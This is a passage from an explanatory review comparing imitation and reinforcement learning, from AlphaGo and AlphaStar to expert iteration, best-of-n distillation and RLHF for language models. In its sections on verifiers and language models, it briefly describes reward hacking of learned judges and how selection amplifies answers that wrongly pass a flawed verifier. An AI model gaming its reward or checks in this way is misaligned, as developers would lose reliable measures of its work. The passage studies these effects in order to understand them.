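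Search made up the rest. Before each move, AlphaGo simulates thousands of possible continuations. It starts with moves the policy network considers likely, evaluates the positions they lead to, and spends more simulations on the moves that turn out well. A version that evaluated positions only by playing quick simulated games, using a second policy trained on human games, was rated 2,416. That version used no reinforcement learning, yet it was rated almost 500 points above the best earlier program. Adding the self-play value network raised the rating to 2,890, close to the 2,908 of the European champion, Fan Hui. A version running on many machines beat Fan 5–0 in October 2015, and a successor beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

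In AlphaGo's search, the policy network trained on human games worked better than the one trained by self-play, presumably, Silver and colleagues write, because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Self-play therefore helped AlphaGo mainly through the value network, partly by supplying fresh training data. When the researchers trained a value network on human games, it memorised who had won them, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. With self-play data, the error was about 0.23 on both.

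AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee is a famous example of a machine finding its own strategy. Imitation, self-play and search all contributed to the program, so the move cannot show what reinforcement learning achieved by itself, although Yue and colleagues use it in their conference slides to illustrate what reinforcement learning can discover.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), was a cleaner test because it used no human games. It started from a network that played at random. For every move of self-play, a search guided by the network ran 1,600 simulations. The network then learned to match the search's move probabilities and to predict the winner, and the improved network guided the next searches. In a sense this is also imitation, but of the program's own search,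 which gets stronger as the network does.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same architecture on human amateur games and gave it a similar search. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours and became much stronger. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

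The experiment is a limited test of imitation. The demonstrators were amateurs, so it doesn't show how well a network trained to imitate professionals would have played. The human-trained network also had a fixed collection of games, whereas self-play generated 4.9 million new ones in three days.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days. Their ratings can be set beside those from 2016, because they held the ratings of several earlier programs fixed:

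| Player | Source of training data | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | Human games | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo without its value network | Human games | Yes | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo on one machine | Human games and self-play | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

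Search adds more than 2,100 rating points to AlphaGo Zero. Even without search, its network is rated about 1,500 points above the 2016 imitation network, although part of that gap comes from a larger and better-designed network. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games therefore gave no lasting advantage in Go. It may not have done harm either, since Master also used hand-designed features that could have held it back.

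AlphaGo Zero provides evidence for the strongest claim about going beyond a demonstrator. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations, which no collection of human games could have demonstrated. It took much longer to learn ladders, a pattern of repeated captures that human beginners learn early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) later applied the same approach to those two games.

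### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is harder to learn from scratch. Players build an economy and command an army in real time while seeing only part of the map. A game has thousands of steps, with around 10²⁶ possible actions at each. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find the long sequence of actions needed to use aircraft well.

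*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, whose training began with imitation. The researchers trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then fine-tuned it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The agents had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's official ladder, higher than 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the fine-tuning games. Compounding errors may partly explain the gap, and the researchers also wanted varied play from this stage more than strong play.

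After 44 days of reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, the final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races. That put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, though up to 180 could have ranked above it. Reinforcement learning improved greatly on imitation, but the final ratings are close to those of the experts in the fine-tuning data. In StarCraft, then, it mostly recovered the strength that imitation had failed to transfer. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players, but AlphaStar's ratings provide no evidence that it did the same.

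Human data continued to shape AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. A penalty discouraged it from drifting away from the imitation policy, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical to good performance. The choice of opponents also mattered, because simple self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. The researchers instead built a league of almost 900 past and present players, some trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.

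### Diplomacy, where self-play learns the wrong conventions

Go and StarCraft matches have one winner and one loser. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and they need temporary allies to do well. Players in the "no-press" version cannot talk, but they still cooperate through their orders. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

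*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, an agent that combined imitation of human games with a search one step ahead. SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular website. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA defeated top human players in a two-player version of the game, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck.

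With seven players the results were very different. The researchers placed one agent of each kind among six copies of another. An agent as good as the other six would score 14.3%:

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six agents improved from human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (two separate training runs) | 2.2% |
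| Agent improved from human play | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did worse than average among agents that play like people, and those agents did very badly among DORAs. Even two DORAs from separate training runs cooperated poorly. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each run settles on its own conventions, such as which of two allies attacks and which supports. Any convention works if everyone follows it, and the rules of the game do not favour the human one.

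The agent that scored 36.3% first learned the human conventions by imitation, then improved on them through reinforcement learning. It did best when the researchers stopped training early and did not update the imitation-trained network that proposed its moves during training. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* used bots in place of people in the seven-player games, so its evidence about human partners is indirect. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), developed a general training method that keeps an agent's play close to human play and tested it in a 200-game tournament with people, some of them experts.

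The difference has a basis in game theory. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. Self-play has no such guarantee when success depends on cooperation, even with unlimited computation. In those games, human examples contain information about what other people will expect, which the reward does not.

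### Imitating a chess engine

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues surpassed their weak human demonstrators by averaging out mistakes. With a superhuman demonstrator, imitation can produce much stronger play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the model rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without looking ahead.

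The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain this. The rating slightly overstates the network's strength, because in overwhelmingly won positions the program used Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2,299. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that people resign lost games the network might have failed to finish, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

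In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2,299, below the 2,711 of the Stockfish version that had supplied the evaluations it was trained on. At that gap, Stockfish would win about nine games in ten. A network from Leela Chess Zero, a project that trains by self-play, was rated 2,418 without search. That is somewhat better than the transformer, but the two networks differ in design and in the information they receive, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods.

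The student's performance also depends on what it learns to predict. In tests, a smaller model solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when trained to predict the value of every move, compared with 65.7% when trained to copy only Stockfish's chosen move. Most of the advantage seems to come from having more data, since each position yields about 30 evaluations but only one best move. A teacher that can score the alternatives is therefore more useful than a record of the moves it chose.

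A superhuman demonstrator does not have to come from reinforcement learning. Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined search with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions, as Silver and colleagues note in their account of AlphaGo. Ruoss and colleagues see a safety advantage in imitating a strong demonstrator. Because imitation requires such a demonstrator and is unlikely to go far beyond it, it has little potential to introduce unknown capabilities suddenly. By the same argument, imitation cannot replace reinforcement learning once no stronger demonstrator is available.

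### Which of these conditions hold for language models

Go has an exact reward, a simulator that takes almost no compute to run, and an opponent that improves as fast as the learner. Language models have some of these for some tasks.

Language-model training most resembles game-playing in its reward, since an answer key or a set of unit tests is nearly as clear as the result of a game. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks have no such check. For these tasks, developers use learned reward models or language-model judges, which leaves room for reward hacking.

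A task that consists only of text, like the problem about Beth's cookies, needs no simulation, and a programming task needs only a machine to run the code. Work that involves customers or laboratory equipment is much harder to simulate. AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at once for each agent in training, which would be impossible with real customers. Yang and colleagues warn that artificial environments help only if actions have the same consequences there as in the real setting.

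A language model also has far more possibilities to explore, about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ compared with 10⁷⁶⁸ for Go, by Yue and colleagues' estimate. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins even when both play at random. Random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a language model has to start from pretraining. Pretraining makes rewards reachable, but Yue and colleagues argue that it also keeps the model's attempts close to what was already likely. They concluded in late 2025 that the open-source methods of the time might not yet have brought language models an "AlphaGo moment".

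The improving opponent is the hardest condition to reproduce, because a fixed set of maths problems does not get harder as the model improves. Researchers have tried to replace the opponent by having the model act as both a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which attempts them, with the difficulty adjusted to the solver's level. Yang and colleagues describe how the proposed tasks can become repetitive or unsolvable, and how the proposer, solver and judge can adapt to one another while results on independent tests stagnate or fall.

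The danger is greatest when nothing outside the model checks its answers. Some methods reward an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers. If a model treats a dozen as ten, most of its attempts at the cookie problem will give 5, and this reward will strengthen the mistake. In Go, scoring games by the rules would eventually have exposed the error.

Language also depends on convention, as Diplomacy does. According to the 2022 Diplomacy paper, agents trained from scratch with an unrestricted message channel would almost certainly not use English. For that reason alone, a model that has to work with people needs human examples, however good its reward is.

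Formal mathematics is the closest counterpart to Go. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combines a pretrained language model with the learning method DeepMind had developed for Go and chess. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the reward is exact and the simulator takes little compute to run. Unlike in Go, no opponent makes the problems harder, so DeepMind had a language model translate a large stock of ordinary maths problems into Lean, and let AlphaProof practise on variations of any problem it could not yet solve.

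## Learning from one's own best attempts: best-of-n distillation and expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero improved by copying moves chosen by its own search. A language model can do something similar with a much cruder search, in which it writes several answers to a problem and a verifier selects the good ones. The model then trains on those answers with the same loss as imitation, but the examples are chosen by score, as in reinforcement learning. If this filtered imitation does as well as full reinforcement learning, selection accounts for most of the benefit, and negative rewards and constant resampling matter less.

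### How the loop works

Expert iteration goes like this:

1. The current model writes n attempts at every problem in a training set.
2. A verifier scores the attempts, and the developers discard the failures and usually the duplicates.
3. The developers fine-tune a model on the remaining attempts, exactly as if a person had written them.
4. The fine-tuned model writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats until accuracy on held-out problems stops rising.

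In best-of-n distillation, the training examples are the highest-scoring attempt out of each n, and one round may be enough.

Suppose a tutor solves each problem of a certain kind 30% of the time. An exact copy of the tutor would also succeed 30% of the time. If the tutor instead tries each problem eight times, a perfect verifier can pick a correct attempt whenever there is one. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the selected answer is right 94% of the time. A student that copied the selected answers exactly would be right 94% of the time on its first try. If the developers also drop the problems where all eight attempts failed, the training data contain no wrong answers, and the student's accuracy then depends on how well it generalises to new problems.

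The calculation assumes that the tutor has a 30% chance of solving each problem. A tutor who always solves three of every ten problems and never solves the other seven will still score 30% after eight attempts, and the filtered examples will cover only those three. Where the assumption holds, best-of-8 scores 94% even if the tutor makes the same mistake in every failed attempt. A low sampling temperature would make such repetition more common.

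In expert iteration, a model trains on its own attempts, so the improvement has to come from selecting which attempts to train on. Training on a large, unfiltered sample would only teach the model the probabilities it already had.

Selection also skews the data towards easy problems. With eight attempts each, a problem the model solves 80% of the time yields 6.4 correct solutions on average, and a problem it solves 2% of the time yields 0.16. Developers can cap the number of solutions per problem, but a problem with no accepted attempts still contributes nothing. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticises the usual practice of giving every problem the same number of attempts, because a very hard problem can take many samples before the verifier accepts one.

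### How far selection moves a model

Two formulas describe the effect of best-of-n. For the win rate, imagine drawing n + 1 attempts and setting one aside. If there are no ties, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. The best of the other n therefore beats the one set aside with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 89% for n = 8. The other formula gives the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one:

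$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 8 this is about 1.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Roughly speaking, a typical best-of-8 answer is 3.3 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Developers prefer this number to be small because a model that has changed little has probably kept its other abilities.

Researchers often quoted the divergence formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate too. Both are close to the truth when the model rarely writes the same answer twice and the scores distinguish all the answers. A verifier that says only right or wrong produces many ties, and then the divergence can be far below the bound. This is how it works out for the tutor, if the verifier chooses at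 random among correct attempts:

| Attempts per problem | Success rate | Upper bound on win rate | Upper bound on divergence | Actual divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 76% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 94% | 89% | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 98% | 3.17 | 1.20 |

Once nearly every selected answer is correct, more attempts leave the policy where it is.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the full best-of-n distribution, which implies that choosing the best of n attempts multiplies the probability of any particular answer by at most n. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance can rise to eight in a million under best-of-8. Repeated rounds compound the effect, because taking the best of n attempts from a best-of-n policy is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original. An ideal student that initially solves a problem 2% of the time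 would reach 15% after one round of best-of-8, 73% after two and nearly 100% after three. Those three rounds use 24 attempts per problem, whereas best-of-512 from the original policy would use 512.

Sessa and colleagues also showed that best-of-n is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the share of the original model's answers that score no higher, with a small correction for ties. The penalty for drifting from the original model has strength 1/(n − 1). A student that perfectly copies the best-of-n answers therefore has a policy that reinforcement learning could also have produced.

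### When the verifier makes mistakes

Now suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in ten. Of 100 attempts by the tutor, it accepts 30 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so 81% of the training examples are correct. On a harder problem with a 2% success rate, only 17% of the training examples are correct. Drawing more attempts produces more examples but doesn't change these proportions.

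Whether further rounds help depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. If it errs at random, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten, and the student's accuracy on the harder problem rises from 2% to 17%, 67% and then 95%. If the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer and rejects the others, accuracy rises to 17% in the first round and stays there. The other 83% of the student's answers are then the kind the verifier wrongly accepts, up from about 10% before training.

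When a reward model gives graded scores, drawing more attempts can make the selected answer worse. If 2% of a model's attempts are wrong answers that the reward model scores above every correct one, best-of-8 selects such an answer 15% of the time and best-of-64 does so 73% of the time. Selecting for high scores finds flaws in the reward model as efficiently as it would find rare good answers, and Sessa and colleagues give this over-optimisation as one reason to keep n small.

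Filtering by answer key has a milder version of the problem, since the cookie solution that reaches 6 by adding 4 and 2 would also go into the training set.

### From household chores to chatbots, 2021–2024

The methods that established this approach are now history, and the models they used were far weaker than today's. Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 345 million parameters, to do chores in a text simulation of a house, such as rinsing an egg and putting it in the microwave. They first fine-tuned it on 42 expert demonstrations, then let it attempt tasks and fine-tuned it further on the attempts that succeeded:

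| Training | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 42 demonstrations | 47% | 40% |
| 42 demonstrations, then its own successes | 69% | 60% |
| 3,553 demonstrations | 91% | 95% |

Practice made up for about half of the missing demonstrations on familiar tasks and about a third on unfamiliar ones. With thousands of good demonstrations, imitation alone worked much better.

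In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. They had many questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They showed a 6-billion-parameter model ten worked examples, had it write out its reasoning for each question, and fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. On a test of common sense, the model reached 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly.

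STaR could not learn from questions that the model kept getting wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answers to those questions, asked it to reason towards them, and then trained it as if it had never seen the hint. This works around the problem of rare successes. But when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and they left the technique out of their own method, ReST-EM.

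In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues ran the loop on a larger scale, using Google's PaLM 2 models, 7,500 competition maths problems and 2,342 programming problems. Training on the models' own correct solutions improved them considerably more than training on solutions written by people. The gains faded after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to a small set of problems. Like Zelikman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round and carried over only the data. Continuing to train the latest model instead gave about the same results on the tasks it was trained on but worse results on others.

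BOND applied best-of-n distillation to chatbots. Google used a version of it for Gemma 1.1, a family of small open models, with a reward model as the verifier. For each prompt, an average of the model's earlier weights generates two answers and the current model generates one. Half of the training loss trains the current model to imitate the better of the first two answers. The other half is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning update, which penalises the current model's answer if it scores below both. In a test on summarising news articles, imitation alone raised the reward less than the policy gradient alone or the two combined.

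### Why copying successes is a policy gradient

The average reward of a policy π on a problem x is the sum, over all possible answers y, of the answer's probability times its reward. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises this average fastest, is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

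If the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out of the average, leaving only the gradient of log π for the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers makes the same update. Of the eight attempts at the cookie problem, only the two that end in 6 contribute to the update, which makes the model more likely to produce them. Zelikman and colleagues derived their filter this way, as an approximation to a policy gradient.

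It is an approximation because the formula requires attempts from the current model. The first update after sampling meets this requirement, but by the thousandth update on the same batch, the attempts come from an outdated version of the model. Singh and colleagues see this as the main difference between their method and standard reinforcement learning, which keeps collecting data from the latest policy. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, which gives the six failures a negative weight. Full reinforcement learning therefore adds fresh attempts and learning from failures to expert iteration, and researchers have tested both additions.

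### Direct comparisons with full reinforcement learning

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT++, which collects fresh attempts at each iteration and trains only on the correct ones. The table gives accuracy with one attempt:

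| Study | Model and test | Before | Successes only | Full reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, after SFT | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, without SFT | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama 2 13B on SVAMP (easier word problems), without SFT | 5% | 69% | 51% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three maths tests | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
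| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, average of the same tests | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

Training only on successful attempts produced at least 94% of the improvement from full reinforcement learning in all five comparisons, and in two of them it produced a larger improvement.

This result does not prove that the two methods are equivalent. Havrilla and colleagues think their methods tied because neither explored much. Given 96 attempts per problem, most of their models of the same size solved about the same share of problems, regardless of how they were trained. A method that explored more might have done better. Their expert iteration also sampled about ten times as many attempts as PPO on GSM8K, although both took around a day to train. When they limited expert iteration to four attempts per question, it needed no more samples than PPO but lost a few percentage points of accuracy.

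Xiong and colleagues' RAFT++ adds a correction for out-of-date attempts and a limit on update size, both taken from reinforcement learning. Without these additions, the successes-only method averaged 52.3% on the Qwen model, four points below GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. The gap might have widened in a longer run.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) found that PPO consistently outperformed expert iteration on small models pretrained from scratch. One model reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but was still below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. More rounds might have narrowed the difference.

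The relative performance of PPO and expert iteration can also change when the verifier is a learned reward model. Havrilla and colleagues point to earlier studies in which PPO satisfied human preferences better than methods like expert iteration. They suggest that PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model helps protect against over-optimising an unreliable reward, and expert iteration lacks this protection.

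### What failures add

With unlimited fresh attempts, learning only from successes and learning only from failures would push a model in the same direction, because raising the chance of a correct answer is the same as lowering the chance of a wrong one. In practice, training uses a handful of attempts per problem and makes several updates from each batch, and under those conditions the two methods behave very differently.

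A model can start the cookie problem with 4 × 2 or with 2 × 12. If it samples the 4 × 2 route and trains on that success, the probability of everything else falls, including the equally good 2 × 12 route. The model then samples 4 × 2 more often, which reinforces it again. Penalising a failed attempt moves some of its probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so both good routes gain.

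Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each half of the signal separately:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
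| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The failures-only model never trained on a correct answer, yet it gained more than 12 points on MATH with one attempt, and its score with 256 attempts did not fall. Training on successes lowered the model's score with 256 attempts by almost six points. The AIME results at 256 attempts are consistent with this but are much weaker evidence, because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

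Zhu and colleagues argue that penalising errors moves probability to alternatives that were already plausible under the model, so it refines existing knowledge and introduces no new behaviour. Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without thinking at length first, and it is much weaker without thinking. Training on failures alone raised its MATH score without thinking to 94.0%, against 94.5% with thinking, while training on successes alone brought no improvement.

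Later work shows that the finding depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the test on three models. On a relative of Zhu and colleagues' main model, training on successes alone or failures alone helped, though less than training on both. On a model that had already learned to reason by distillation, either alone made performance worse. On a third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes taught it to guess answers without working them out, while training on failures eventually produced garbled text. Penalizing wrong answers shifts probability to other outputs, and after enough penalties some of it goes to nonsense. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with this by watching for a runaway rise in the randomness of the model's output and evaluating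 the last version saved before it.

The effect on variety appears more general. *EAPO* (2026) describes the same pattern for open-ended questions, where training on successes quickly made a model's answers shorter and more uniform, while training on failures kept them varied and made them longer.

Training on some failures hurts performance. Xiong and colleagues ran a plain policy gradient with a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, and it improved markedly once they removed the problems on which every attempt had failed. GRPO already ignores those problems, and they attribute most of its improvement over the plain method to this. The result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' if failures help mainly when the model has a good alternative to fall back on, which it probably lacks on problems it never solves.

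### How fresh the attempts need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the attempts is replaced by the latest version. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with GRPO. In the offline setting, the starting model wrote all the attempts in advance. One set of runs practised maths with an answer key, and another practised general requests with a reward model:

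| Training | New model writes the attempts | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Win rate on general requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline training captured only about half of the improvement on both maths and general requests. Periodically updating the model that generates the attempts recovered nearly all of the rest. Updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step on maths, but was too unstable to use on general requests. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments also favoured online training, so the advantage of fresh attempts doesn't depend on having known correct answers.

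Expert iteration is a form of semi-online training that replaces the model generating the attempts only once per round. These results suggest that replacing it so infrequently lowers performance only slightly, provided there is more than one round. However, they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the gap between methods on maths is often within the margin of error.

### Whether this counts as imitation

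These methods can be called imitation or reinforcement learning, depending on whether one looks at the loss or at the source of the improvement. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, and the training code for a single round may show nothing else. But the verifier's selection creates the demonstrator that the student copies, and in later rounds that demonstrator is an improved version of the student.

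Filtered training removes the main guarantee of imitation, that a good copy behaves much like its demonstrator. In the case with the unreliable verifier, a plain copy would have given the deceptive kind of answer about 10% of the time, as its demonstrator did, but filtered training raised that to 83%. The same process raises a tutor's success rate from 30% to 94%, and it can't produce that gain without also amplifying the verifier's errors.

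Filtering for correct answers matters less when the examples come from a different, stronger model than when a model trains on its own attempts. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that all ended in wrong answers. The model still improved a great deal, and finished only 5–10% behind one trained on correct solutions. Most of what it learned came from copying the teacher's way of reasoning, so "imitation" is a fair description even with a filter. When a model trains on its own attempts, all the improvement comes from the verifier, and repeated rounds are better described as reinforcement learning that discards failed attempts. This distinction matters for any safety rule that permits either imitation or reinforcement learning and forbids the other.

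## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Training a model on its own filtered attempts is hard to classify as either imitation or reinforcement learning. The two are easier to distinguish when one copy of the model trains on demonstrations from people or worked solutions and another trains on a reward. Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed imitation in early experiments of this kind. Several replies since 2025 attribute much of its lead to poor demonstrations and short imitation training.

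### Human judgements against human demonstrations

The first large comparisons used RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries. To train the reward model, they paid labellers to choose the better summary in almost 65,000 pairs.

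In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred a summary from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the one a Reddit user had written. For an imitation-only model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The researchers sampled from all the models at temperature 0, which could have helped the imitation-only model by averaging out its demonstrators' scattered mistakes, but labellers still preferred the demonstrators' summaries more often.

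Length explains about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to like. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The advantage also carried over to news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise. The RLHF model scored 5.25 out of 7 and the supervised model 4.41, while a model fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.40. But when the researchers optimised too hard against an earlier reward model, the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

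Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests, with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the largest RLHF model to an SFT model of the same size 73% of the time. They also preferred the smallest RLHF model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The SFT baseline was strong, because the researchers trained it for 16 passes over the data and picked the version that the reward model scored highest. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some pretraining text reversed most of the decline.

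People can recognise better answers than they can write, so a model trained on their judgements can beat its demonstrators. But these experiments changed the kind of human data as well as the training method, and the RLHF models had more data. Ouyang and colleagues had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit users' unpaid summaries of their own posts as demonstrations, a fairly easy standard to beat. They acknowledge that a fair test would have spent as much labeller time on writing good demonstrations, which they could not afford.

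Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on the same summarisation task, which separates the effect of learning from comparisons from the effect of fresh sampling. Their 1.4-billion-parameter SFT model beat the human summaries 26.2% of the time. Offline DPO on the human preference pairs raised this to 49.7%. The same number of online updates, on the model's own fresh summaries, raised it to 56.1%. Nearly 80% of the improvement over SFT therefore required no fresh sampling, and the share was about the same for a model twice the size. In such experiments, much of what RLHF added over imitation probably came from learning from comparisons, which include examples of what people liked less.

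Another way to isolate the method is to keep the demonstrations and change only the training objective. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward from the demonstrations themselves. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of it that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\bigl(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\bigr)^2\right]$$

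The first term is ordinary SFT. In the second, v is a learned estimate of how promising the text is so far, s′ is the text after the next token a, and γ is the discount factor. The second term pushes each token's log-probability to match the change in v it causes. With λ = 0, only SFT remains. On grade-school maths and summarisation, this method made small gains over SFT and produced more varied outputs in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The small gains fit the view that most of RLHF's advantage comes from the new human judgements.

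Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs, particularly those very different from the training data, but gave much less varied answers to any one prompt. This matters little to a user who wants one good answer, but it may be a serious drawback for a lab that plans to sample hundreds of answers and keep the best.

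### New rules at test time

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed the tasks.

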